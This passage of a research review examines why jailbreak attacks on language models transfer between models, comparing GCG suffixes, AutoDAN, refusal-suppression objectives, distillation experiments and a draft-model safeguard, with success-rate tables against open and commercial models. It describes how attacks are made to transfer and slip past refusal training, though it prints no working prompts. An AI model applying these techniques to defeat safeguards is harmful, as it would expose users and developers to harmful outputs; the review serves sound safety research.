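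Meade and colleagues do not think their results contradict the original data. They repeated part of the 2023 experiment with the original settings, including 500 search steps, the refusal-phrase judge and the best of three suffixes. The attack success rates on Guanaco, MPT and Vicuna were similar to those first reported. The same suffixes failed on Llama 2 7B Chat, for which Zou and colleagues had reported no transfer rate. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

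The two studies therefore reach different conclusions mainly because they tested different targets. The judge and the length of the search could have mattered too, since Meade and colleagues' main searches averaged about 1,730 steps, long enough to overfit. But the suffixes from the shorter search also failed on Llama 2 7B Chat. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find suffixes that transfer to preference-optimized models, not that no such suffixes exist.

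### Fine-tuning alone and preference optimization

Meade and colleagues then tested how well supervised fine-tuning alone protects a model. They fine-tuned three copies of the Llama 2 7B base model: one on conversations with answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, one on ordinary instructions with a few hundred safety examples, and one on examples that a base model had written by following guidelines. All three refused most harmful requests, almost as reliably as the preference-optimized models did.

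They were much easier to attack with suffixes. After 100 search steps, GCG had raised the attack success rate by at least 40 points on each of them, but had not raised it at all on Llama 2 7B Chat. Even the best suffixes from 21 groups of source models did almost nothing to Llama 2 7B Chat or one of the Starling models, but they transferred well to Koala and to the model with a few hundred safety examples. Suffixes found on the fine-tuned models usually also worked on new kinds of request, including hate speech.

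All three fine-tuned models and Llama 2 7B Chat came from the same base model, yet they differed greatly in how well they resisted suffixes. Vulnerability to this attack therefore depends heavily on later training. Suffixes that defeated Vicuna's light refusal training rarely defeated Llama 2 Chat's. Suffixes found on a base model would probably do no better, though Meade and colleagues did not test any.

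Preference optimization may not explain the difference. In the one controlled comparison, the researchers trained two versions of a 1.3B Llama on the same data, one with fine-tuning and one with DPO, and GCG broke both equally fast. They suggest that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work well. Several of the robust models had also been tested extensively by people trying to break them. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, was among the easiest targets. Preference optimization could partly be a sign that a developer put more work into safety.

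### Searches that transfer better

Two 2025 studies raised transfer rates by changing the search objective. Yang and colleagues loosened GCG's requirements for the source model's answer. They tested the resulting prompts on 200 harmful requests, scored the results with the HarmBench classifier, and averaged three runs.

| Target | From Llama 3 8B, GCG (%) | From Llama 3 8B, new objective (%) | From Llama 2 7B, GCG (%) | From Llama 2 7B, new objective (%) |
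|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8 | 88.2 | 18.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.5 | 87.5 | 25.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8 | 72.2 | 57.3 | 80.2 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 24.0 | 58.8 | 32.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4 | 5.8 | 13.5 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 15.8 |
| The other Llama | 2.2 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Average | 18.4 | 50.3 | 20.5 | 49.9 |

The average attack success rate rose to about 50%, but the targets fell into two groups. The new objective made weakly defended models very easy to attack, while GPT-4, Gemma and the two Llama chat models still resisted about 80% or more of the prompts. The result is therefore compatible with Meade and colleagues' finding.

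The version of Vicuna in the table comes from the same base model as Llama 2 7B Chat, but GCG prompts from Llama 2 worked on it about as often as those from Llama 3. Sharing a base model gave no clear advantage here, unlike in LoopLLM's tests of endless output.

The second study, *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025), had more success against commercial models. It added a term to the search that targets the source model's internal refusal signal, and combined this with GCG and with AutoDAN, which starts from a handwritten prompt and keeps the text readable. The source model was Llama 3 8B. The table gives the ASR of a single suffix on 50 new requests.

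| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-4o mini (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GCG with the new term | 86 | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| AutoDAN | 72 | 14 | 60 | 56 |
| AutoDAN with the new term | 90 | 52 | 86 | 76 |

AutoDAN with the new term also succeeded on 48% to 66% of requests to OpenAI's early reasoning models (o1-preview, o1-mini and o3-mini) and on 90% of those to DeepSeek's. The type of attack mattered as much as the new term. AutoDAN without the term did far better on GPT-4o than GCG with it, so some of the success probably came from AutoDAN's handwritten starting prompt. SCAV, an existing attack also based on AutoDAN, reached 60% on GPT-4o and 54% on GPT-4.

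These figures are for the best of 50 suffixes, whereas Meade and colleagues averaged three. With plain GCG, transfer to one version of Mistral 7B was 22% when Huang and colleagues applied each suffix only to the request it came from, and 82% when they applied the best of the 50 to every request. Huang and colleagues define the best suffix separately for each pair of source and target models, which implies trying all 50 on the target first. An attacker who can do that may find a good suffix even if most transfer badly, but on Llama 2 and Llama 3 the best GCG suffix also transferred poorly.

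*TAO-Attack* (2026) found a similar divide between targets. One suffix built on Vicuna 7B succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. The source model can matter too. In *Snare* (2026), a version of the *TrapSuffix* work, suffixes from Llama 3 8B transferred to other families better than those from Vicuna 13B or Qwen2.5 7B. Yang and colleagues' two source models, however, gave nearly equal averages.

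### Thirteen attacks compared

Suffixes are only one kind of jailbreak. Xu and colleagues compared 13 attacks. They built prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) and tried them on three open targets (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B).

| Attack | Type | Average target ASR (%) | Average transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Search guided by token probabilities | 43.42 | 0.46 |
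| PAP | Human-designed strategy | 35.83 | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM | Human-designed strategy | 32.25 | 0.43 |
| ActorBreaker | Conversation over several turns | 30.59 | 0.62 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Prompts written by another model | 30.00 | 0.65 |
| PAIR | Prompts written by another model | 28.37 | 1.34 |
| Flip | Rearranged text | 22.92 | 1.32 |
| Multijail | Model-specific flaw | 19.15 | 0.95 |
| CodeAttacker | Human-designed strategy | 18.04 | 0.42 |
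| DrAttack | Human-designed strategy | 11.42 | 2.62 |
| GPTFuzzer | Varied templates | 7.84 | 0.31 |
| BON | Rearranged text | 4.08 | 0.42 |
| CipherChat | Model-specific flaw | 3.73 | 0.14 |

The 13 rates average about 22%. An attack's type doesn't reliably predict how well it transfers, since the four human-designed strategies alone range from 11% to 36%. Success on a source model isn't a reliable predictor either. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 87.5% of requests when Xu and colleagues ran it directly on Qwen2.5 7B, but its average transfer rate was below 8%.

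All three targets are open models of modest size, and in two of the 12 pairings the source and target come from the same developer, so the highest figure, 43%, is not an estimate for commercial systems. In the survey's direct tests, LLM-Adaptive succeeded on 97% of requests to Llama 3 8B, 5% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none to o1-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash. ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside a harmless-looking task, succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% to o1-mini. A comparison with commercial targets could therefore have ranked the attacks very differently.

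A few prompts may work on almost every model, at least among similar ones. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, 151 of the 3,212 jailbreak prompts (4.7%) worked at least 90% of the time on every model compared. For two models with different pretraining data, only about 0.4% of prompts worked at least 90% of the time on one and at most 10% of the time on the other. All of these models were small and had identical safety training. Such large differences are probably more common among commercial models, which are larger and vary in their safety training.

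### The same prompts on successive releases

If alignment steadily improved, a fixed set of prompts should work less often on each new release of a product. Early tests fitted this pattern. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) tried the same handwritten templates on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. Most worked much less often on the June version, and only nine worked more often, usually slightly. But for each of the 100 harmful questions, at least one template still worked on the June version. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) found that prompts succeeded substantially less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the average success rate on GPT-4 remained high.

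Later comparisons were less consistent. *Robustness Over Time* (2023, later extended to 2024 models) found that the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the one released the following January. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o did better than earlier versions on nearly every measure. Huang and colleagues' best suffix worked on 76% of requests to GPT-4o but only 52% of those to the older GPT-4. Hammouri and colleagues found that token cycles also worked better on GPT-4o than on GPT-4.

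Xu and colleagues describe a large gap between older and newer models, but their averages only partly support this. Across the 13 attacks, the average attack success rate was 59.2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 16.8% on o1-mini and 23.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 61.8% on Qwen3 235B, which was released in 2025. Many of the attacks generate new prompts for each model, so these averages measure how easy a model is to break rather than whether old prompts still work on it.

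A product can also change between named releases. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated its attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. Every attack except PAIR became less successful on GPT-3.5, while results on GPT-4 were more stable. Results still fluctuated slightly when the version name stayed the same. The researchers suspect unannounced updates, though random variation between answers could also explain this.

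### Closed models from 2025 and 2026

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 attacks that had received the highest harm score on gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and tested them unchanged on closed models. Each attack puts a harmful request at the end of an invented conversation. The attacks succeeded at high rates on GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. On Claude Opus 4.7, only 7 of the 40 (17.5%) got a clearly harmful answer, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6 did (15%).

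Two of the three vulnerable models come from the same developer as the source model, so they are not fully independent of it. The third, Gemini, comes from a different developer, which shows that the attack can transfer between developers. With only 40 attacks, the margin of error for the Claude Opus figure is about 12 percentage points, but the gap between Claude and the other models is too large to be due to chance. All the attacks had already succeeded on the source model, so the rates are conditional on that success and would be lower if the test had included failed attacks.

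Attacks through images did much worse in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026). The researchers built an image on Qwen2-VL 7B, a small open model that can read pictures. Compared with no attack, the image raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 24% to 26% on GPT-5 and lowered it from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers attribute the failure to the gap in size between the source and the targets. Such a gap doesn't always prevent transfer, since Huang and colleagues' suffixes came from an 8B model and worked on GPT-4o. But *ContextualJailbreak* also concludes that larger open models make better sources, so size may still matter for some attacks. Newer closed models have since overtaken those in both studies, and neither study tested GCG suffixes on the newer ones.

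### What closed systems hide

A failed attack on a commercial service does not show that the model resisted it. A filter may have blocked the prompt, a hidden system prompt may have included instructions to be careful, or the company may have trained the model on that attack.

Zou and colleagues noticed such a filter in Claude's chat interface that seemed to be absent from the developer version. Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 service rejected some prompts before they reached the model. Patching is also likely, since Zou and colleagues told the companies about their attack before publishing it and expected their printed examples to stop working.

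Single GCG suffixes succeeded against GPT-4 on about 29% to 35% of requests in Zou and colleagues' tests, 6% to 7% in Yang and colleagues' and none in Huang and colleagues'. The first two groups used different versions of GPT-4, from March and November 2023. All three used different judges, and the source models also differed. OpenAI may also have patched the model between tests. Any of these could explain the decline, so its causes are hard to separate.

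Judges can distort comparisons by overcounting or undercounting successes. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that a widely used method of judging with GPT-4 overestimated success by 27% on average. Huang and colleagues report that their judge missed two to three times as many successes for their own attack as for earlier ones, partly because some answers were in other languages. Their attack success rate on GPT-4o fell from 76% to 56% when they switched to HarmBench, but the switch changed both the requests and the judge.

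Testing each prompt only once adds uncertainty. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), a version of Angell and colleagues' study, nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and highest possible scores across ten answers.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tries to control some of these differences. It sends every request to every system twice under the same conditions, once alone and once with the attack, and records the model version and the judge's settings. The design still can't show whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

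### Transfer as a warning signal

Defenders can also use transfer. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) first send each prompt to a very small model, which writes 20 draft answers. A safety classifier then checks the drafts. If it flags more than 15% as unsafe, the system refuses the prompt without running the large model.

The idea came from testing attacks built on three large models against six small ones with 125 million to about 1 billion parameters. The attacks transferred inconsistently, but the defence doesn't need reliable transfer, because ordinary prompts almost never led to an unsafe draft, while many attack prompts led to at least a few.

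This system reduced the rate of missed attacks by 32.4% on average compared with a classifier that reads only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG but only 7.74% for AutoDAN. Both systems handled 98% of ordinary prompts correctly. This system took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. Checking the large model's answer instead took from 8.8 seconds to more than five minutes, including the wait for the answer.

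It isn't clear that the system detects transfer in the usual sense. One of the two small models used in the defence, OPT 125M, is a base model, so it may respond unsafely to a harmful request even without a suffix. Cai and colleagues compared attack prompts with harmless ones, but not with the same harmful requests without the attack. The drafts may therefore reveal a harmful topic rather than a shared weakness. Either signal is useful to the defender, but if the drafts reveal the topic, harmless questions about sensitive subjects could trigger more false alarms than the ordinary prompts in the test did.

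An attacker who knows about the system could look for prompts that work on the large model but produce safe drafts. Cai and colleagues think this would be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens. Zou and colleagues are less optimistic about filters in general, and note that attackers in image recognition have always managed to fool the detector and the model together.

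## Statistical and interventional studies of why attacks transfer

Transfer rates vary so much between pairs of models that some researchers have looked for the causes inside the models. They can measure many models and prompts to see what correlates with transfer, or change one thing and see whether transfer changes. The second approach gives better evidence of a cause. The main studies do both, but their correlations rest on far more data than their interventions. None of them compares a base model with its official aligned version.

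### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

Angell and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks transfer better between models that process ordinary text in similar ways. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 10,329 attacked prompts ten times, about two million answers in total. The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs of source and target.

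Models are hard to compare directly because their internal activations are lists of numbers that differ in length and meaning. The researchers got round this by comparing neighbours. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt, about four fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they then found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Two models count as similar if they tend to place the same prompts close together:

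similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|, where G and G′ are the two models' sets of (prompt, neighbour) pairs.

If two models shared 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33. Two random lists would share about one of their 100 neighbours, for a score of about 0.005. Scores above 0.5, or about 67 shared neighbours, were rare. The researchers used harmless prompts so that the score wouldn't simply reflect whether two models refuse the same requests.

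For each pair of models, they used the AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. Highly similar pairs never showed weak transfer by this measure. Dissimilar pairs varied, and some transferred well. High similarity therefore seems to be sufficient but not necessary for good prediction among these models.

The AUROC for each pair of models was an average of the two directions of transfer. This leaves 190 distinct results instead of 380 and hides cases where jailbreaks transfer well from model A to model B but badly from B to A.

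In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described the overall correlation as loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, so the tighter correlation is based on 15 distinct pairs. The researchers chose the layer for measuring similarity because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the correlation look a little stronger than it is.

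A more serious problem is that models from the same family usually had more similar activations. Angell noted that they may share training data, or that one may have been trained on another's outputs. They probably had similar safety training too. Any of these could make the same jailbreaks work on both models and also make their activations similar, without the similarity causing the transfer.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the published version of the study, also reports that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. It argues that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. Differences in ability could explain part of this gap, since a model has to decode a cipher before it can give a harmful answer. In an example from the talk, a model that received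 a request without its vowels partly misunderstood it and gave unhelpful advice.

### Training one model to imitate another

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made three source models more like their targets through distillation, in which one model trains on another's answers. Each source trained for a single pass on its target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, so the target never had to answer a harmful request. The training data also contained 5,120 of the source's own refusals of harmful requests. Angell said that without these refusals, the training would have destroyed the source's safeguards.

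The researchers then ran a GCG-based search on each source, before and after the distillation, and tried the resulting suffixes on the target. The paper shows the changes in transfer only in charts, so the table's last column gives the approximate relative increases Angell described in the talk.

| Source | Target it imitated | Rise in similarity | Rise in suffix transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.10 to 0.12 | Marginal |
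| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10 to 0.12 | Almost 50% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 2 27B | 0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) | More than 50% |

For the largest pair, similarity rose from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. Distilling an 8B Llama into a 3B model from the same family hardly changed the similarity.

The study also measured transfer on the fixed set of 10,329 prompts. For prompts that were strong on the source model, average success on the target model rose during distillation in all three pairs. Angell called these gains "a little bit marginal", though they were larger for the largest pair.

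In this second result, the distillation changed only which prompts counted as strong on the source. The prompts and the target stayed the same, so no prompt can have become more effective against the target. For example, one role-play jailbreak had a strength of nearly 0.9 on Qwen2.5 7B but was weak on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen had trained on Llama's harmless answers, it mostly refused that jailbreak too. Prompts of this type then dropped out of the strong set, which would raise the average success of the remaining prompts on Llama. An attacker could still use the distilled model to choose better prompts, but this doesn't show that the two models gained a new shared weakness.

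The GCG results are better evidence, because the search produced new suffixes after the distillation, and these transferred better at every strength threshold. But the results come from three pairs, one training setup and one kind of attack. The most useful additional control would be a source trained on a different model's answers. If its suffixes also transferred better to the original target, the cause would be the extra training rather than the source's resemblance to the target. A listener at the talk raised a similar doubt about why Qwen had become safer, and Angell replied that the evidence could not show which explanation was right.

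The timing doesn't fit neatly either, because similarity rose quickly and then levelled off while transfer followed a different course. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the similarity score is at best a partial measure of whatever distillation changed.

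Even so, the experiment makes it more plausible that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's outputs helped Zou and colleagues' suffixes work on GPT-3.5. Distillation on harmless answers seems to improve transfer, at least for the larger pairs. A company can't prevent such distillation by refusing harmful requests, since the attacker doesn't need to make any. Angell and colleagues therefore recommend adding safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers.

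### How a suffix moves a model away from refusal

Ball and colleagues studied individual prompts and suffixes instead of whole models. They used Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. They first studied whether a suffix built for one harmful request also worked on other requests to the same model, and then whether suffixes transferred between two of the models.

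Their analysis uses the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests. Let v be this direction, a(p) the model's activation at the end of request p, and a(p+s) its activation when suffix s follows the request. They define three quantities:

- Refusal connectivity = a(p) · v. This is how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction.
- Suffix push = a(p) · v − a(p+s) · v. This is how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal.
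- Orthogonal shift = ‖d − ((d · v)/(v · v)) v‖, where d = a(p+s) − a(p). This is how far the suffix moves the activation in every other direction.

In two dimensions, suppose v is (1, 0), the request produces the activation (5, 1), and adding a suffix changes it to (2, 5). The refusal connectivity is 5, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 990,000 combinations of a request and a suffix built for a different request. The regression accounted for differences in how easy each request is to jailbreak and how effective each suffix is. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the log-odds of success when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay at their averages.

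| | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained by the three quantities and their interactions | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

The push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna. For a typical request and suffix on Qwen, raising the push by one standard deviation increases the predicted chance of success from about 3% to 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same change increases it only from about 0.14% to 0.4%.

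The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. When the researchers tested it alone, a larger shift was associated with greater success on all four models. When they included the other quantities, the association reversed for Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes that move the activation far probably tend to move it in several directions at once, so the push may account for much of the orthogonal shift's apparent benefit.

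Refusal connectivity had the opposite pattern. Alone, it predicted success only on Vicuna, but in the joint regression it predicted success on three models. This may be partly arithmetic, because the push is the difference between the activation's starting and final positions along the refusal direction. For a given push, a request that starts higher also finishes higher, so the joint result roughly means that a suffix works when it leaves the activation low enough along that direction.

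That describes well how suffixes succeed, but it only partly explains why they transfer. If the refusal direction controls refusal, almost any suffix that stops a model from refusing has to lower the activation along it. The regression doesn't show why the same suffix has this effect on many requests, or on a second model. Measuring the push on a target also requires access to its activations, which outsiders don't have for a closed model.

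Ball and colleagues found that similarity in meaning between two requests had little influence on how well a suffix transferred between them. Similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success when measured with each model's own activations, and at most 0.6% when measured with a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences. This doesn't contradict Angell and colleagues, who studied similarity between models, not between requests.

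### Changing the requests and the search

Ball and colleagues followed the regressions with two kinds of intervention. First, they had Vicuna write ten new versions of each request and tested whether versions that activated the refusal direction less were easier to jailbreak. The correlations were in the expected direction but very weak, at −0.08 on Qwen (less than 1% of the variation) and −0.18 on Llama 3.2 (about 3%). Some of the new versions could also place the request in a hypothetical scenario, so rephrasing may have weakened refusal in other ways.

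They then changed GCG's objective on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push or a larger orthogonal shift. They tried six weights for each change and tested the suffixes on 20 requests. With the best weight, favouring the push raised average success from 1.38% to 2.14%, and favouring the orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%. With the largest weights, the suffixes were less successful than those from plain GCG.

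The relative gains were substantial, but the attacks still rarely succeeded. The researchers also chose the best of six weights using the same results they then compared with plain GCG, which favours the new objective. The result for the orthogonal shift is the weaker of the two, because the test used only five suffixes per request and produced 53 successes instead of 29 in 2,000 attempts.

Both changes to the search were tested on a single model, so they show that a larger push can help a suffix work on more requests, but not whether it helps the suffix work on another model. Huang and colleagues' experiments come closer to showing that it does, because suffixes built to suppress the source model's refusal signal worked much better on several OpenAI models. The effect of weakening refusal on the source model therefore seems to carry over to some target models, even ones from a different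 developer.

### From the harder model to the easier one

Ball and colleagues exchanged suffixes between Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B. Suffixes from Llama, which they describe as the more aligned model, worked on Qwen more often than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama. In the regression for transfer from Llama to Qwen, all three quantities had significant effects, with coefficients of −1.26 for connectivity, 1.34 for push and 0.53 for orthogonal shift. From Qwen to Llama, successes were so rare that no effects were significant.

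One explanation is that a search on a model that is harder to attack has to produce a stronger suffix, which is more than strong enough for an easier model. A search on the easier model can succeed with a suffix that is too weak for the harder one. If so, suffixes found on a well-defended source model should transfer better.

A simpler explanation is that Qwen is easier to attack, whichever model the suffix was built on. The regressions suggest that this is at least partly true. When suffixes were tested on the model they were built on, the predicted chance of success for a typical request and suffix was about 3% on Qwen and 0.14% on Llama. Suffixes built on Llama had a lower predicted chance of success on Qwen than Qwen's own, at about 0.15%.

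Researchers could separate the two explanations by trying suffixes from both sources on the same third model. Such tests have given mixed results. Llama 3 8B was the best of the three sources in *Snare*, which supports the first explanation. But Meade and colleagues found that even suffixes from preference-optimized models did not transfer reliably to other such models. A strong source may help against weak targets but not be enough against strong ones.

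The asymmetry comes from one pair of small models that also differ in size, developer and training data, so it only suggests a general rule about alignment. It does fit the broader pattern that attacks transfer most easily to models with little safety training.

### Attacks on text and attacks on activations

A text jailbreak can work on models with very different internals, but image jailbreaks have mostly failed to transfer between models that accept images. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains this by distinguishing data-space attacks, which target a model's input, from representation-space attacks, which target its internal activations.

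The theory starts with a simple model, f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ turns the input x into a list of activations and w turns those activations into an output. A second model uses φ′(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w′ = Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel out, so both models give the same output for every input, even though their activations differ. Any change to the input therefore affects both outputs equally, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly.

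By contrast, adding a vector δ directly to the activations changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). If w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q is a rotation by 90 degrees, the attack changes the first model's output by 1. In the second model, Qδ is (0, 1), so the output doesn't change.

If Q is a random rotation or reflection in H dimensions, an attack designed for the first model is equally likely to push the second model's output in the right or the wrong direction. The average size of the effect on the second model is about √(2/(πH)) times the effect on the first. With 4,096 dimensions, typical of a 7B or 8B language model, that ratio is about 1.2%.

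The first half of the theory is true almost by definition, because it assumes that the two models give identical outputs. Real models don't, so the theory can't predict how often a text jailbreak will transfer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation. The useful part is the second half, which shows that two models can behave identically and still be immune to activation attacks developed on the other.

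Their experiments fit this account. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Attacks on images transferred well between the classifiers, while attacks on internal activations mostly did not, except for some at the first layer. For language models, they used soft prompts, which are learned lists of numbers inserted in front of the text's internal representation and which an ordinary user can't type. On eight models in three size groups, soft prompts that broke the model they were trained on had almost no effect on the others, although the attack was unstable and sometimes failed on the original model too.

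To see whether matching internals would restore transfer, they fine-tuned a 3B Llama on three datasets and saved copies during training. Soft prompts found on one of the resulting 13 models usually worked on the others they tried, often as well as on the source. The average cosine similarity between the activations of any two of these models was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from separate developers. (A value of 1 means that the activations point in the same direction.)

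A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), was less informative because it was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned copies but also as high as 0.99 for some pairs of separately developed models. CKA compares the overall arrangement of activations and ignores rotation, which is the difference that stops a soft prompt from transferring. The neighbour measure used by Angell and colleagues also ignores rotation, so it is better suited to text attacks than to soft prompts, because text attacks don't depend on the two models using the same coordinates.

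Gupta and colleagues also built text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tested them, without any images, on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100% for a single suffix. There was some sign that suffixes transferred better between models built on the same language model, but sharing an image component made little difference. The 2026 version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues that text attacks transfer more easily than image attacks because text enters through a shared set of discrete tokens, whereas each model converts images into activations in its own way.

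Different families of language models often split text into different tokens, but a base model and its aligned version normally split it the same way. A suffix or cycle found on one therefore reaches the other almost unchanged, apart from the chat template around it. So the failure of activation attacks is no reason to expect text attacks between such models to fail.

### What the findings predict for base and aligned models

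All 20 models in Angell and colleagues' study were instruction-tuned, and all four in Ball and colleagues' had undergone safety training. Gupta and colleagues may have included two base models among their eight language models, since they list Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 13B without "Instruct" or "Chat", but they didn't pair either with its own aligned version. The 3B Llama that they fine-tuned may also have been a base model, but the paper doesn't specify. If it was, the soft prompts still worked after light instruction tuning of up to 800 training steps, far less than a developer's full alignment.

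The findings lead to opposite predictions about whether jailbreaks found on a base model will work on its aligned version. The two models start from the same weights and probably represent harmless text in very similar ways. Highly similar pairs never showed weak transfer, so the jailbreaks should transfer well. But the aligned version is much harder to jailbreak, and suffixes from Qwen rarely worked on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak than Qwen. This suggests that transfer to the aligned version should be poor.

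A listener at Angell's talk made essentially this objection, saying that Llama would have almost the same representations before and after refusal training but very different refusal behaviour. Angell accepted that someone could construct such a counterexample. He defended the use of harmless prompts by saying that they make the test harder, so a correlation found with them is more impressive. That is a fair point about the 20 models he tested, which had all learned to refuse, but it doesn't address a pair in which only one model has learned to.

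The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because Angell and colleagues' similarity result is based on transfer averaged over both directions. A pair of models could have a moderate score even if prompts transferred very well from the aligned model to the base model and poorly in reverse. The AUROC can also be high even when very few prompts succeed, because it measures only ranking.

For a base model, the ranking might be poor. Strength depends on how useful the model's harmful answers are, so nearly all prompts would score low on a base model that usually rambled and high on one that usually complied. In either case, the scores would be of little help in predicting which prompts could overcome an aligned model's refusal.

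The asymmetry therefore seems the better guide to whether jailbreaks transfer. Even if the two versions represented everything else identically, a prompt that reduces refusal enough to overcome the base model's weak refusal could fail to overcome the aligned version's stronger refusal. The prompt could well reduce refusal less in the aligned version too, since Du and colleagues found that alignment moves the refusal direction.

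Similarity should matter more for attacks that don't have to overcome refusal, such as token cycles and the wrong-answer prompts used as fingerprints. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that some fingerprints from a base model still worked on its official aligned version. The asymmetry may also apply to cycles, though more weakly, since alignment teaches a model to end its answers.

A direct test would run the same suffix search on a base model and its aligned version, then try each set of suffixes on the other model and on an unrelated third one. Results on the third model would show whether the aligned version produces stronger suffixes or the base version is just an easier target. The researchers would also have to choose how to measure similarity, since Angell and colleagues recorded activations at the end of a chat template, which a base model has not learned to use. The listener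 at the talk suggested measuring similarity on harmful and borderline requests instead of harmless ones. The two measures could differ greatly for a base model and its aligned version, and comparing them would show which one predicts transfer.
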